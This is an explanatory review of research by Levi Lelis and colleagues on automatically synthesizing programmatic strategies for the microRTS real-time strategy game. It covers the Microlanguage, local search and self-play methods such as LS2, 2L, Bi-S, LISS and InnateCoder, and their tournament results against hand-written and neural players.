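# Levi Lelis and colleagues on synthesizing programmatic strategies for real-time strategy games

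## The game, the language and the basic search

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of computer programs. Since 2021, Levi Lelis of the University of Alberta and colleagues, many of them at the Brazilian universities of São Paulo and Viçosa, have applied it to microRTS, a small real-time strategy game made for research. In such games, players gather resources, build, raise an army and fight, all at the same time and without taking turns. The group's systems write short programs that take the current state of the game and return an action for every unit the player controls. The systems change a program at random, play it against an opponent, and keep the change if the results are good, rather than training a neural network to play. The first system, LS2, appeared in 2021, and InnateCoder followed in 2025.

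### microRTS

Santiago Ontañón developed MicroRTS as a simpler alternative to commercial games such as StarCraft. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a two-player game on a rectangular grid. Each side has stationary buildings and mobile units. Bases store resources and produce workers, while barracks produce combat units. Workers collect resources and construct buildings, and can also fight, though poorly.

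The three combat units are light, heavy and ranged. Ranged units can strike from a distance, while every other unit has to stand next to its target, as described in *microPhantom* (2020). Heavy units are strong against light ones, light against ranged, and ranged against heavy, according to *Constrained optimization under uncertainty for decision-making problems* (2019). A light unit takes 80 time steps to train and 8 to move one cell, while a ranged unit takes 100 to train and 10 to move one cell.

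A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's units and buildings. If neither side does so within a fixed number of game cycles, the match is a draw. The microRTS AI competition's *General Rules* (2025) set this limit at 5,000 cycles for 16×16 maps. In each cycle, a player has only 100 milliseconds to choose actions for all units. A player has about 35 moves to choose from in chess and about 180 in Go, but researchers have counted more than 10²² possible combinations of unit actions in a single microRTS position on a 16×16 map.

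Maps differ enough to need different strategies. On NoWhereToRun, a 9×8 map, a column of resource cells separates the two players, and each starts with a base, five resources and no workers. BloodBath is 64×64, with the bases near opposite corners. The synthesizers therefore write a program for one map at a time. In the version of the game that Lelis's group uses, both players see the whole map and nothing is random, so the same two programs on the same map always produce the same match.

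### Why programs

The work began with a two-page proposal by Mariño (2019), *Learning Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games with Genetic Programming*. Game-playing algorithms of the time handled the large number of possible moves by considering only the actions that a few hand-written strategies recommended. Mariño objected that this limited the player to what experts had already thought of, and proposed using genetic programming, which evolves programs over many generations, to produce strategies that were new and easy for people to interpret. These strategies would still have served to narrow down the moves that a search algorithm examined.

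Two years later, in 2021, Mariño, Moraes and colleagues presented LS2 in *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games*, this time using the program itself as the player. Their reasons came mostly from the games industry. Studios already control artificial opponents with scripts, because a designer can read a script, predict what it will do and edit it. But writing one by hand takes slow trial and error, and a script tuned for one map may be the wrong one when a player creates another. Scripts also need little computing time. An algorithm that searches through future moves needs time at every decision, and in a commercial game it has to share that time with the graphics, while a finished program only has to execute a few lines. Mariño and colleagues concede that scripts might not play as well as search or reinforcement learning.

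The first microRTS competition, in 2017, gave some evidence that a simple program could compete with search methods in the game. POLightRush, a hard-coded bot that assigns one worker to harvest, builds a barracks and sends out light units continuously, had a win rate of 67.2% in the main track, compared with 68.2% for the best entry, which combined two search methods.

### The Microlanguage

LS2 and its successors write their programs in the Microlanguage, a domain-specific language (DSL), which is a small programming language for one task. Its grammar determines which programs can be written. The language has commands that tell a unit what to do and true-or-false tests, such as whether the player has a certain number of workers or whether an enemy is in range. Conditionals (if, then, else) make a command depend on a test, and loops go through the player's units one by one.

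Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), in *InnateCoder*, print the later version of the grammar. Its seven commands take these forms:

| Command | Effect | Possible forms |
|---|---|---|
| build(type, direction, number) | Puts up a base or barracks on a neighbouring cell | 6 × 5 × 16 = 480 |
| train(type, direction, number) | Produces units of a type, up to the number given | 6 × 5 × 16 = 480 |
| moveToUnit(side, criterion) | Moves towards a friendly or enemy unit, such as the closest | 2 × 7 = 14 |
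| attack(criterion) | Attacks an enemy unit, such as the weakest | 7 |
| harvest(number) | Sends that many workers to collect resources | 16 |
| attackIfInRange() | Attacks an enemy that comes within range | 1 |
| moveAway() | Moves away from the player's own base | 1 |

That makes 999 single commands. Nearly half are useless, because the grammar permits commands such as training a barracks or building a worker; without those, 519 remain. The tests come in 349 forms. One conditional with a command in each branch can therefore take 349 × 999 × 999 forms, about 348 million, and a plain sequence of five commands can take about 10¹⁵, too many for any computer to try each one in a game.

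The commands are also coarse. An order to attack the closest enemy, for example, leaves the path and the timing of each attack to built-in routines. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, argue that such scripted execution cannot control individual units as well as a trained network can.

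One rule governs how a program runs: a unit keeps the first action it receives in a decision. Later lines cannot overwrite it, so earlier lines have priority. A unit that reaches the end of the program without an action stays idle, as Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis (2022), in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?*, note. Here is a small program, written for illustration:

```
1  for (Unit u)
2      u.train(Worker, Down, 3)
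3      u.harvest(1)
4      if (hasNumberOfUnits(Worker, 3)) then
5          u.attack(Closest)
6      u.moveToUnit(Ally, Closest)
```

Suppose a player owns a base and two workers and can afford a third.

- **The base** receives its action in line 2 and starts to train a worker. Nothing below that line affects it.
- **The first worker** cannot train anything, so line 2 passes it by. Line 3 sends it to harvest.
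- **The second worker** finds the single harvesting job taken. The test in line 4 fails, since there are only two workers so far, and line 6 moves it towards the nearest friendly unit.

Once the third worker appears, the base has reached its limit of three and stands idle. The first worker keeps harvesting because it already has an action when line 5 would send it to attack. The second and third workers go to attack the closest enemy. If one of them dies, the count drops to two, the test fails again, and the survivor turns back while the base trains a replacement. The workers therefore attack in waves, although no line of the program specifies this. The order of the lines also matters. If line 3 were moved below line 5, all three workers would attack and the player's income would stop.

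A single loop finishes with one unit before it moves to the next, so a less important action by one unit can come before a more important action by another. If the program also contained an order to build a barracks, a worker early in the loop might spend the resources that the base needed for training. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, describe the usual solution, a nested loop that contains the training command. This inner loop runs through all the units until it finds the base, before the outer loop goes on to its next line. The commands that follow can use only the remaining resources.

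The 2021 grammar permitted conditionals inside a loop and several loops in a row, but no loop within a loop and no conditional within a conditional. The later grammar, of which Medeiros and colleagues printed an early form, allows both. Nested loops bring only a modest gain for setting priorities, since two loops in a row produce much the same order. Nested conditionals add more, because the language has no "and", so a program can require two conditions at once only by putting one test inside another. The later grammar also treats every statement as the same kind of part, so a search can put a loop or a conditional anywhere a command could go. The older moveToUnit took four parameters, while the new one takes two, and the older language had more built-in functions. Programs from 2021 do not run on the later interpreter, so a difference in strength between LS2 and a later system may come partly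 from the language and not from the search.

### The goal

Mariño and colleagues state what the search is looking for in one formula, given here in slightly simpler notation:

$$\max_{p \in D} \; \min_{q \in D} \; V(s_0, p, q)$$

*D* is the set of all programs in the language, *s₀* is the starting position on the map, and *V* is the value of the match to the player who runs program *p* against an opponent who runs *q*, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The inner part of the formula grades each program *p* by its worst result against any opposing program, and the outer part chooses the *p* with the best grade. A program that beats weak opponents but loses to one good one has a grade of −1.

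According to Mariño and colleagues, the two programs that solve the formula form a Nash equilibrium, a pair from which neither side can gain by switching alone, provided both sides have to use programs in the language. This restriction matters because a human opponent's Java program may do things the Microlanguage cannot express. The claim also holds only if such a pair exists, which the formula does not guarantee. If a language had only three programs, which beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, each would have a worst case of −1, and in any pairing at least one side would do better to switch. An equilibrium would then exist only if the players could pick their programs at random.

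The inner minimum can't be computed in practice, because that would take a match against every program in *D*. It is easier to look for the program that does best against one given opponent. This program is called the best response to that opponent, and a search can approximate it by playing matches. To tackle the whole problem, iterated best response (IBR) starts with an arbitrary strategy, looks for a best response to it, then for a best response to that one, and so on until the computing budget runs out. IBR is the simplest form of self-play, in which a system improves its strategies by playing them against others it has generated.

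### The 2021 search

LS2 first trims the language to suit the map and then runs a cautious version of this loop:

1. Write a random program. The system begins with the grammar's start symbol and applies randomly chosen rules until only finished code remains. This program is the first champion.
2. Produce 90 challengers: 70 mutated copies of the champion and 20 entirely new random programs.
3. Play each challenger against the champion twice, swapping sides, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw.
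4. Take the challenger with the most points, breaking ties at random. It replaces the champion if it won both matches, or won one and drew the other. Otherwise the champion stays.
5. Go back to step 2, for 400 rounds in all, and return the last champion.

Mutation works on the program's syntax tree, a drawing of the program in which every part is a branch. In simplified form, the example program looks like this:

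```
for each unit u
├── train(Worker, Down, 3)
├── harvest(1)
├── if
│   ├── test: hasNumberOfUnits(Worker, 3)
│   └── then: attack(Closest)
└── moveToUnit(Ally, Closest)
```

The system picks a branching point at random, cuts off everything below it and grows a new branch from the grammar's rules. A cut at the root of the tree replaces the whole program. The new branch has to be of the same kind as the old one, so the result is always a valid program. If the cut falls on the test, for example, the random replacement might be opponentHasUnitInPlayerRange(), which is true when an enemy is within reach of one of the player's units. The two spare workers would then wait beside the nearest friendly unit and attack when an enemy comes close, instead of setting out as soon as there are three workers in all. This change makes an attacking program defensive, and two matches against the original decide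 whether it is an improvement.

Many mutations don't change how a program plays. For example, if a player never builds a barracks, an order to train heavy units has no effect, so replacing it with a different order to train heavy units changes nothing. Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, measured how common this is in the later grammar. They generated 50 random programs, mutated each one 1,000 times and compared the actions of original and mutant on three maps. On average, 19% of the mutants behaved exactly like the original, though the figure varied widely. At that rate, about 13 of LS2's 70 mutants in each round would behave exactly like the original. These mutants can't replace the champion, because a challenger needs one and a half points out of two. The game has no randomness, so a program that plays both sides against an equivalent program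 always scores exactly one.

That rule also distinguishes LS2 from plain IBR, which adopts the newest response whether or not it beats the old strategy. In *Choosing Well Your Opponents*, Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) describe a weakness of both methods, which is that they use only the latest strategy as the opponent. In a game with rock-paper-scissors dynamics, the search can then cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to one from a few rounds earlier. LS2 would not detect this because it never replays old strategies.

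With these settings, a run plays 400 rounds × (70 + 20) programs × 2 matches = 72,000 matches. On a machine with 56 processor cores, Mariño and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for a run on the smaller maps (about 40 matches a second) and seven hours on a 24×24 map (fewer than three a second). They did ten runs for each map, then held a tournament among the ten final champions to choose the program to report. Each run tries 36,000 challengers, a tiny sample of the possible programs. The later grammar allows about 10¹⁵ sequences of five commands alone.

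## Three ways to improve the search

The systems that followed LS2 were designed to get more out of each match. Their designers had to choose which opponents a candidate strategy plays, how to score it when it loses, and which changes to try.

### Which opponents to train against

In 2023, Moraes and colleagues used a toy game, Poachers and Rangers, to show how IBR can go in circles. Poachers choose which gates of a national park to attack, and rangers choose which to defend. The rangers win if they defend every gate under attack, and otherwise the poachers win. The rangers should obviously defend all the gates, but a program needs a separate instruction for each one, and random changes are slow to build up a long list. With two gates, IBR can run like this:

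1. The rangers start by defending gate 2.
2. The poachers respond by attacking gate 1.
3. The rangers respond by defending gate 1.
4. The poachers respond by attacking gate 2.
5. The rangers respond by defending gate 2, which is where they started.

Defending both gates would also have won in steps 3 and 5. But it would have scored no better than defending one, so nothing steered the search towards the longer program.

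Fictitious play, a method from 1951, makes each candidate play every opponent found so far, with equal weight. Once the poachers have produced one attack on gate 1 and another on gate 2, only a program that defends both gates beats them all. But after 50 rounds, grading one candidate takes 50 times as many matches as under IBR, even if most of the old opponents no longer make a difference.

Double oracle uses a smaller pool. It plays all the strategies found so far against one another, works out the equilibrium of that small game, and trains only against the strategies that the equilibrium uses. Moraes and colleagues give an example with five gates where this loses information. The table shows the results for the rangers:

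| | Attack 1 | Attack 1, 2, 3 | Attack 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend 2 | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Defend 1, 2, 4 | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Defend 1, 2, 3 | Win | Win | Loss |

The attack on gates 1, 2 and 5 beats every program the rangers have, so the poachers' equilibrium strategy is that attack alone. The next ranger program only has to defend those three gates. It can leave gate 3 open even though an earlier program defended it, so the search may have to rediscover that defence.

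Moraes and colleagues' own method, Local Learner (2L), starts with all the opponents and drops the redundant ones. During each search, it records which candidates each opponent beats. It then looks for the smallest group of opponents that still beats every candidate the full pool beat. Suppose the rangers' pool contains "defend 2" and "defend 1 and 2", and the search for a poacher program has tried attacking gate 1 and attacking gate 2. "Defend 2" stops only one attack and "defend 1 and 2" stops both, so 2L drops "defend 2". Finding the smallest group would take too long, so 2L uses a greedy shortcut. It keeps the opponent that beats the most candidates, then the one that beats the most of the remaining candidates, and so on.

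This can go wrong if the search tries too few candidates. If it never tries an attack on gate 1, a strategy that defends gate 1 looks useless and 2L drops it. As a safeguard, 2L plays each new strategy against every earlier strategy, including those it has dropped. If a dropped strategy wins, 2L puts it back in the pool and repeats the search.

Moraes and colleagues compared the four methods using the same local search, hill climbing, which mutates a program and keeps the mutant only if it scores higher. In Poachers and Rangers, 2L learned to defend more gates than any other method did from the same number of games. Fictitious play came second and IBR last. In another toy game, monkeys compete to climb higher up a tree, so only the latest and best opponent matters. 2L, IBR and double oracle did equally well in this game, while fictitious play came last because it kept playing opponents it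 no longer needed.

On seven microRTS maps, 2L's programs had a winning rate of 78% against IBR's, 59% against fictitious play's and 57% against double oracle's. The results varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 34 percentage points. Programs from fictitious play and double oracle had winning rates of 77% and 78% against IBR's. Most of the improvement over IBR therefore came from using more than one opponent, and choosing carefully which ones to keep added less.

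### What to reward while every candidate still loses

At the start of a search against a strong opponent, every candidate loses. A program that gathers resources, builds a barracks and narrowly loses scores the same zero as one whose units never move. Two systems address this problem, and both use simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse program. It replaces program *p* with its mutant *p′* with probability

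$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\left(\frac{\beta\,(\Psi(p')-\Psi(p))}{T}\right)\right)$$

Here Ψ is the program's score, *β* is a constant that sets how strict the search is, and *T* is a "temperature" that falls with every step. Medeiros and colleagues scored each program by the share of two matches it won, with *β* at 200 and a starting temperature of 100. The search always accepts a mutant that scores at least as well as the original. If the mutant wins one match fewer, the chance of acceptance is about 37% at the starting temperature and about 1 in 22,000 after ten steps, when the temperature is 10. The search can move away from a mediocre program early, and later it behaves like hill climbing. The run ends after about 110 steps, and a new one starts from the best program it found.

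Annealing alone does not help when every candidate scores zero. Every mutant then ties with the original, so the search accepts them all and wanders at random.

Medeiros and colleagues' solution in 2022 was sketch learning, which also rewards a candidate for resembling a recorded player:

1. Record two matches by some player, who can be a weak one.
2. Play each candidate against the target opponent, and compare the units it trains and the resources it collects with the recording. If the candidate trains 4 ranged units and the recorded player trained 10, the score for ranged units is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The average over all unit types and resources measures the resemblance.
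3. Rank candidates by matches won, and use resemblance only to break ties.

Resemblance alone decides between candidates while they all lose, and it matters less once some of them win. With annealing, a "sketch" is a complete program that gives the search a useful starting structure, and the search can still replace any part of it. The term usually means an unfinished program with gaps to fill.

The target opponent was COAC, a competition winner written by human programmers. Two of the recorded players, a simple script called Ranged Rush and a tree-search player called A3N, lost every match against COAC. But the search reached winning rates near 100% against COAC even when it imitated A3N. Without sketches, annealing never produced a program that could beat COAC on the larger maps.

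A weak player can help because it still does some necessary things. Medeiros and colleagues also tested Can't Stop, a dice game in which players must stop rolling to keep their progress. A player that chose at random won only about 2.8% of matches against the target opponent, but it stopped about half the time. Imitating its results led the search to programs with a rule for when to stop. In both games, copying individual actions worked less well than copying results. In microRTS, a player may build a barracks only once in a match, so a program can reproduce nearly all the recorded actions and still miss the one that makes ranged units possible.

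Sketch learning needs a recording. *Show Me the Way! Bilevel Search for Synthesizing Programmatic Strategies* (Aleixo and Lelis, 2023) replaces the recording with targets that the system learns as it searches. The system, Bi-S, runs two searches together. One sets targets for seven features: the number of units to train of each of the four mobile types, the number of bases and barracks to build, and the number of resources to collect. The other uses annealing to search for a program, starting from the stored program closest to the target. It again compares programs by match results first and uses closeness to the target to break ties.

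Suppose the target is five workers and one barracks, and two candidates both lose. One trained five workers but built no barracks, so its closeness is 1 + 0 = 1. The other trained four workers and built the barracks, so it ranks higher, with a closeness of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. Bi-S then updates its record of how well programs with each feature value did and chooses the more successful values more often in later targets.

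Aleixo and Lelis ran Bi-S ten times on each of three maps, and it did better than plain annealing under both IBR and fictitious play. Their 24-player tournament used a variant, Bi-S+, which also starts with programs stored from another map. Its winning rate was 89% with IBR and 88% with fictitious play, compared with 64% and 65% for plain annealing. The stored programs probably explain little of the gap under IBR, where they made no noticeable difference to the learning curves. They may explain more of it under fictitious play, where they sped up the search. Sketch learning scored between 75% and 80% in the same tournament. Bi-S doesn't need a recording, but someone still has to choose the features by hand.

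### Which changes to try

The search can waste matches on useless mutations even with better opponents and better scores. LS2 already reduced this waste in 2021 by shrinking the language before the search began. Its component Lasi does the shrinking and needs one recorded match on the map. For that match, Mariño and colleagues had A3N play against itself, with 500 milliseconds per decision instead of the usual 100.

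Lasi tries to reproduce every recorded action with as few commands as possible, which is a set cover problem. It solves this greedily, much as 2L does with opponents. Suppose a match contains ten actions. The command attack(Closest) would reproduce six of them, attack(Weakest) four of the same six, and harvest(2) the remaining four. Lasi keeps attack(Closest), which covers the most actions, then harvest(2), which covers the rest, and deletes attack(Weakest). It also deletes every condition that was always true or always false during the match, because a program can reproduce the match without it.

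With Lasi, LS2 had an average winning rate of 68.6% over four maps, compared with 54.7% for the same search without it. In direct matches between the two versions, LS2 scored 74%, 59% and 90% on the three smaller maps. The two tied 50–50 on the 24×24 map in the published results, although Mariño and colleagues write that LS2 won more direct matches on every map. LS2 still did better there against the whole field, with 82.6% compared with 67.4%. Lasi is risky because it deletes commands permanently. If A3N had no use for a command in the recorded match, LS2 cannot use it either, however valuable it might be.

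In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis leave the language whole and change the mutations instead. Their method, library-induced semantic spaces (LISS), builds a library of program parts that behave differently from one another:

1. Run 2L on a training map and keep all the programs that the search generates.
2. Cut each program into parts, one for each branch of its syntax tree.
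3. Run every part on 400 stored game positions and list the actions it returns.
4. Keep one part for each distinct list of actions.
5. On a new map, mutate a program by replacing a branch with a random library part of the same kind. One time in five, use new random code instead, so that the search can still reach every program in the language.

For example, harvest(50) and harvest(100) return the same actions if the player never has more than 50 workers in the stored positions, so only one of them enters the library.

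When mutations used only library parts, 1% of the mutants behaved exactly like the original program, compared with 19% under ordinary mutation. The search in these experiments tries 1,000 mutants before each move, so using only library parts reduces the number of duplicates from about 190 to about 10. If one mutation in five still uses random code, there are nearly 50.

Moraes and Lelis ran LISS 30 times on each of six maps. It beat plain 2L by a large margin on five of them. On the sixth, a simple program that trains a ranged unit and attacks is very strong, and all the methods did about equally well. Plain 2L does not use a training map, so Moraes and Lelis also tested a version of 2L that starts from the finished program for the training map. On Chambers, a 32×32 map, that program was strong from the start, but LISS soon caught up and overtook it. LISS beat the new version on the same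 five maps, so its advantage came from more than a good starting program.

LISS still needs a run on another map to fill its library. InnateCoder gets its library from a large language model instead. Moraes and colleagues gave GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 a description of microRTS and the grammar of the Microlanguage, and asked for 120 programs. InnateCoder cuts these programs into parts and removes duplicates, much as LISS does. The search then uses a library part for 60% of its mutations and random code for the rest. It makes no further calls to the language model, which keeps the cost low.

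For example, one of Llama's programs for the 64×64 map was weak as a whole but contained a nested loop that prioritizes training workers, up to five. Strong programs often contain the same structure, and InnateCoder can use it without the rest of Llama's program.

Over 30 runs on each of four maps, InnateCoder often needed far fewer games than plain hill climbing to reach the same winning rate. It got similar results with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and did about as well with the older GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4o. Even the best of the 120 complete programs the models wrote played poorly.

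They also tried two libraries built without a language model. One took its parts from random programs, and the other from the best programs the search had found so far. In microRTS, both did worse than hill climbing with no library. This complicates the case for LISS, because these libraries also contained only parts that behaved differently from one another. Evidently the parts have to be useful as well as varied.

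A larger library helps up to a point. On one 16×8 map, libraries of 5,000 parts did better than those of 1,400 or fewer, but libraries of 7,000 and 30,000 did no better than those of 5,000. In one finished program for that map, 8 of the 14 lines came from four parts in a library of 5,000. None of the four was in a library of 1,400 from another run.

GPT-4o's training data may have included microRTS programs. Moraes and colleagues argue that this did not affect the results, since a model that could reproduce good solutions would have written better programs. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not reproduce whole programs, but it could still have reproduced useful fragments, and InnateCoder takes fragments from the model's programs.

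### Coding agents in 2026

InnateCoder's language models wrote their programs without seeing how they played. A coding agent, by contrast, can run a program, look at the score and revise it. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, tested how much this helps on 14 games with continuous movement, from finding a path through a maze to football. All the programs had to use one small language. Each method had 20 minutes per game, and the scores are relative to symbolic search:

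| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone (Codex with GPT-5.5) | 0.76 | about 540 |
| Symbolic search alone | 1.00 | about 2 million |
| Both combined | 1.23 | about 171,000 |

The symbolic search tries all programs up to a certain size, starting with the shortest, and skips forms that dozens of hand-written rules mark as redundant or unhelpful. In the combined method, the agent writes a program with one gap and sets a maximum size for the missing piece. The search tries every piece that fits and returns the best ones with their scores. The agent then keeps the outline, changes it or allows a larger piece. The combined method beat symbolic search on 12 of the 14 games, tied on one and lost on one.

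The agent's weakness was settling on one idea too early. In one game, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear and then collects it. Symbolic search found that the mouse should press the button many times before collecting anything, but the agent working alone missed this. Gumin and colleagues also describe a 2026 system by Jiayi Weng in which a coding agent revises game controllers written in ordinary Python. Its reported scores are competitive with those of a standard reinforcement learning method.

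In InnateCoder (2025), language models' whole programs were useful mainly as a source of parts for the search to assemble. These results show that a coding agent that tests its own work can do more, reaching about three-quarters of the score of a strong search. In the combined method, unlike in InnateCoder, the agent designs the whole program and the search fills in a part.

Gumin and colleagues did not test microRTS. Their symbolic search tested about 1,700 programs a second on a laptop, while LS2 ran only about 40 matches a second on a much larger machine. Exhaustive search would test far fewer programs at that speed, so an agent that needs only a few hundred tests might compare better with it.

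## How strong the programs are against human-written and competition players

Most of the gains described so far are over other versions of the same search. Lelis's group also tested the programs against scripts by professional programmers, players that search through future moves, neural networks, and winners of the annual microRTS competition. Nearly all the results are winning rates, calculated as wins plus half the draws, divided by matches played.

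### Four programmers

For the 2021 test of LS2, Mariño and colleagues recruited four professional programmers with an average of 5.5 years of programming experience. All had taken a course in artificial intelligence, and three had played a real-time strategy game at least once. Each watched a ten-minute video, received a manual for the Microlanguage and wrote one script for each of four maps. They had no time limit and spent an average of 66 minutes on the four scripts combined. LS2 used the same language but trimmed it before searching.

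The scripts then played in a tournament with 17 players on each map. The table shows winning rates against all the other players for LS2, the programmers (P1 to P4) and GNS. GNS was the best of the tree-search players, which look ahead through possible moves during the match.

| Map | LS2 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | GNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 83.9% | 62.2% | 76.5% | 55.1% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
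| 9×8 | 39.4% | 62.8% | 99.4% | 89.0% | 16.9% | 70.4% |
| 18×8 | 68.5% | 34.7% | 80.3% | 71.6% | 35.6% | 53.8% |
| 24×24 | 82.6% | 45.9% | 63.0% | 38.9% | 74.8% | 69.4% |
| All four | 68.6% | 51.4% | 79.8% | 63.6% | 50.8% | 68.9% |

LS2 had the highest winning rate on two maps and P2 on the other two. Overall, LS2 did better than three of the four programmers and about as well as GNS. But in direct matches, P2 beat LS2 on three of the four maps, including the 8×8 map, where LS2 had the highest winning rate. LS2 scored only 36% against P2 there but did better against many of the other opponents. On the 9×8 map, LS2 lost every match to P2.

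LS2's entry for each map was also the best of ten runs, which took five hours for each small map and 70 hours for the 24×24 map. The programmers spent about 15 minutes per map, and each entered a single script. Picking the best of the four human scripts for each map would give the humans an average of about 83%.

The study therefore shows that LS2 can compete with scripts that programmers new to microRTS write quickly, but not how it would do against a script that someone had spent a long time refining. The competition is a better source of such scripts because it offers prize money.

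### The competition and its winners

Goodfriend (2024) reports in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* that hand-written scripts won most of the early competitions. COAC, by Victor Le, won in 2020, and Mayari won next. Both are hand-written Java programs. Goodfriend's RAISocketAI then became the first winner trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards it receives while playing. In Goodfriend's tests without performance constraints, it regularly beat the two previous winners. Leenders and colleagues report that a bot called TMA won in 2024.

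COAC was the first of these winners to face synthesized programs. In 2022, Medeiros and colleagues reached winning rates near 100% against it on four maps. COAC was also their training opponent on those maps, so the search could exploit any of COAC's fixed habits, including ones other players didn't share. The result shows that COAC has weaknesses and that the Microlanguage can express programs that exploit them, but such a program could still lose to most other players.

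In experiments by Leenders and colleagues in 2026, results varied widely with strategy and opponent. Their player has a neural network that controls the units and follows orders about strategy. When ordered to build ranged units, it won every decided game against COAC. Against another bot, ObiBotKenobi, it won all seven games with light units but only one of eight with ranged units. They also trained an ordinary network against opponents including COAC and Mayari. It won at least 98% of decided games against each of those two, but only 1% against RAISocketAI, which it had not met in training.

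### The 2023 tournaments

The results for Bi-S and 2L are better evidence of general strength, because both trained by self-play and played COAC and Mayari only in the final test. Aleixo and Lelis ran a 24-player tournament on three maps, in which the two versions of Bi-S+ scored 89% and 88%, COAC 77% and Mayari 74%. Mayari scored 87% on the 24×24 map, slightly above the 85% of one Bi-S+ version, but only 65% on the 64×64 map.

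These are averages against the whole field, and five of the 24 players scored under 20%. Aleixo and Lelis do not report head-to-head results, so it is unclear whether Bi-S+ beat COAC and Mayari or only beat the weaker players more reliably than they did.

Moraes and colleagues do give direct results for 2L, from a tournament with eight players on seven maps:

| Player | Against the whole field | 2L's winning rate against it |
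|---|---|---|
| 2L | 72% | – |
| Mayari | 62% | 66% |
| COAC | 43% | 76% |

2L was the only player with a winning rate above 50% against every opponent. But its results varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 19 percentage points against Mayari and 22 against COAC. Much of this variation probably comes from the maps. WorkerRush, a simple script that attacks with large numbers of workers, had a standard deviation of 36 points against COAC, although neither program changed between tournaments. An average of 76% can therefore include maps on which 2L did badly.

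COAC scored 77% in one tournament and 43% in the other, both held in the same year. The tournaments had only two maps in common, and half the players in the second were synthesizers from Lelis's group. A player's average score depends heavily on its opponents, so head-to-head results are a better guide to strength.

### Results against three winners

The next two systems, LISS and InnateCoder, also faced RAISocketAI. In *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, Moraes and Lelis report LISS's winning rate on each of six maps. The three winners had been designed, trained or tested for only two of these maps. On the other four, RAISocketAI used networks trained for maps of the same size.

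| Map | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the winners** | | | |
| NoWhereToRun (9×8) | 55% | 57.5% | 40.8% |
| BloodBath (64×64) | 67.5% | 90% | 100% |
| **Unfamiliar to the winners** | | | |
| itsNotSafe (15×14) | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| letMeOut (16×8) | 72.5% | 88.3% | 60% |
| Barricades (24×24) | 45% | 65% | 97.5% |
| Chambers (32×32) | 37.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
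| **Average of all six** | 62.9% | 73.9% | 83.1% |

LISS did better against RAISocketAI on maps that RAISocketAI was not prepared for, averaging 89% on these unfamiliar maps and 70% on familiar ones. Familiarity made almost no difference against the two hand-written programs. LISS averaged 64% on unfamiliar maps and 61% on familiar ones against COAC, and 74% on both against Mayari. Its worst results against COAC were on two unfamiliar maps, Barricades and Chambers. Its lead over the hand-written programs is therefore not just due to unfamiliar maps, though it varies widely from map to map.

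InnateCoder's results are less consistent. Moraes and colleagues tested three versions on four maps, which differ in the language model that supplied the library of program parts:

| Source of the library | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 71.3% | 36.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 43.8% | 58.2% | 70.0% | 57.3% |
| Both | 70.1% | 46.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |

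Each version scored below 50% against a different one of the three winners. Adding GPT-4o's programs to Llama's raised the score against COAC by 26 points and lowered it against Mayari by 12. Moraes and colleagues attribute this to training by self-play, which prepares a program for opponents written in the Microlanguage, while the winners can do things that no such opponent does. Better results in self-play therefore don't necessarily mean better results against a particular winner.

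Chance may also explain part of the 34-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama against RAISocketAI. The test used nine programs drawn at random from 30, and the published averages don't include a measure of spread. The two models gave similar results when the group measured learning speed over all 30 runs, so a real gap that large would be surprising.

### Neural networks and the control of single units

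Moraes and colleagues also compared InnateCoder with a network trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They trained 15 networks and ran InnateCoder 15 times on a 16×16 map, with 300 million game steps for each run. They then paired each network with one InnateCoder program and had the two play ten matches. InnateCoder won more than 70% of the matches, and no network did better than five wins and five losses. This was despite the networks having an advantage, since each played only from the starting position it had trained for. Each network took about three days to train on a machine with a graphics processor, while InnateCoder needed less than 36 hours on a single ordinary processor.

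The networks learned by self-play alone, which makes them a natural comparison for InnateCoder, but stronger networks existed. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), whose *Gym-μRTS* is the source of this PPO setup, got their best result from a network trained against COAC and a range of other bots rather than by self-play. It won 91% of its matches on a 16×16 map and outperformed every bot in their test. RAISocketAI would also have been a harder opponent. Leenders and colleagues rank it first of 13 players on the 16×16 map that Moraes and colleagues used, but InnateCoder played RAISocketAI only on other maps.

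RAISocketAI was also the only one of the three winners to beat LISS on the 9×8 map, NoWhereToRun. Moraes and Lelis attribute this to its control of individual units in combat. For example, a ranged unit facing a heavy unit, which can only strike from the next cell, should shoot while the enemy approaches and step back before it arrives. A network that chooses every unit's action can learn to do this. A Microlanguage program can order an attack or a move towards another unit, but it has no command for stepping to a particular cell.

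Fine control matters most on small maps, where armies are small and meet early, so losing one unit can decide the match. On large maps, players have more time to build an economy and choose the right mix of units, and the language expresses these strategies well. Large maps are also harder for networks to learn. The best network from Huang and colleagues took 63 hours to train on a 16×16 map, and a 64×64 map has 16 times as many cells. LISS won every match against RAISocketAI on a map of that size.

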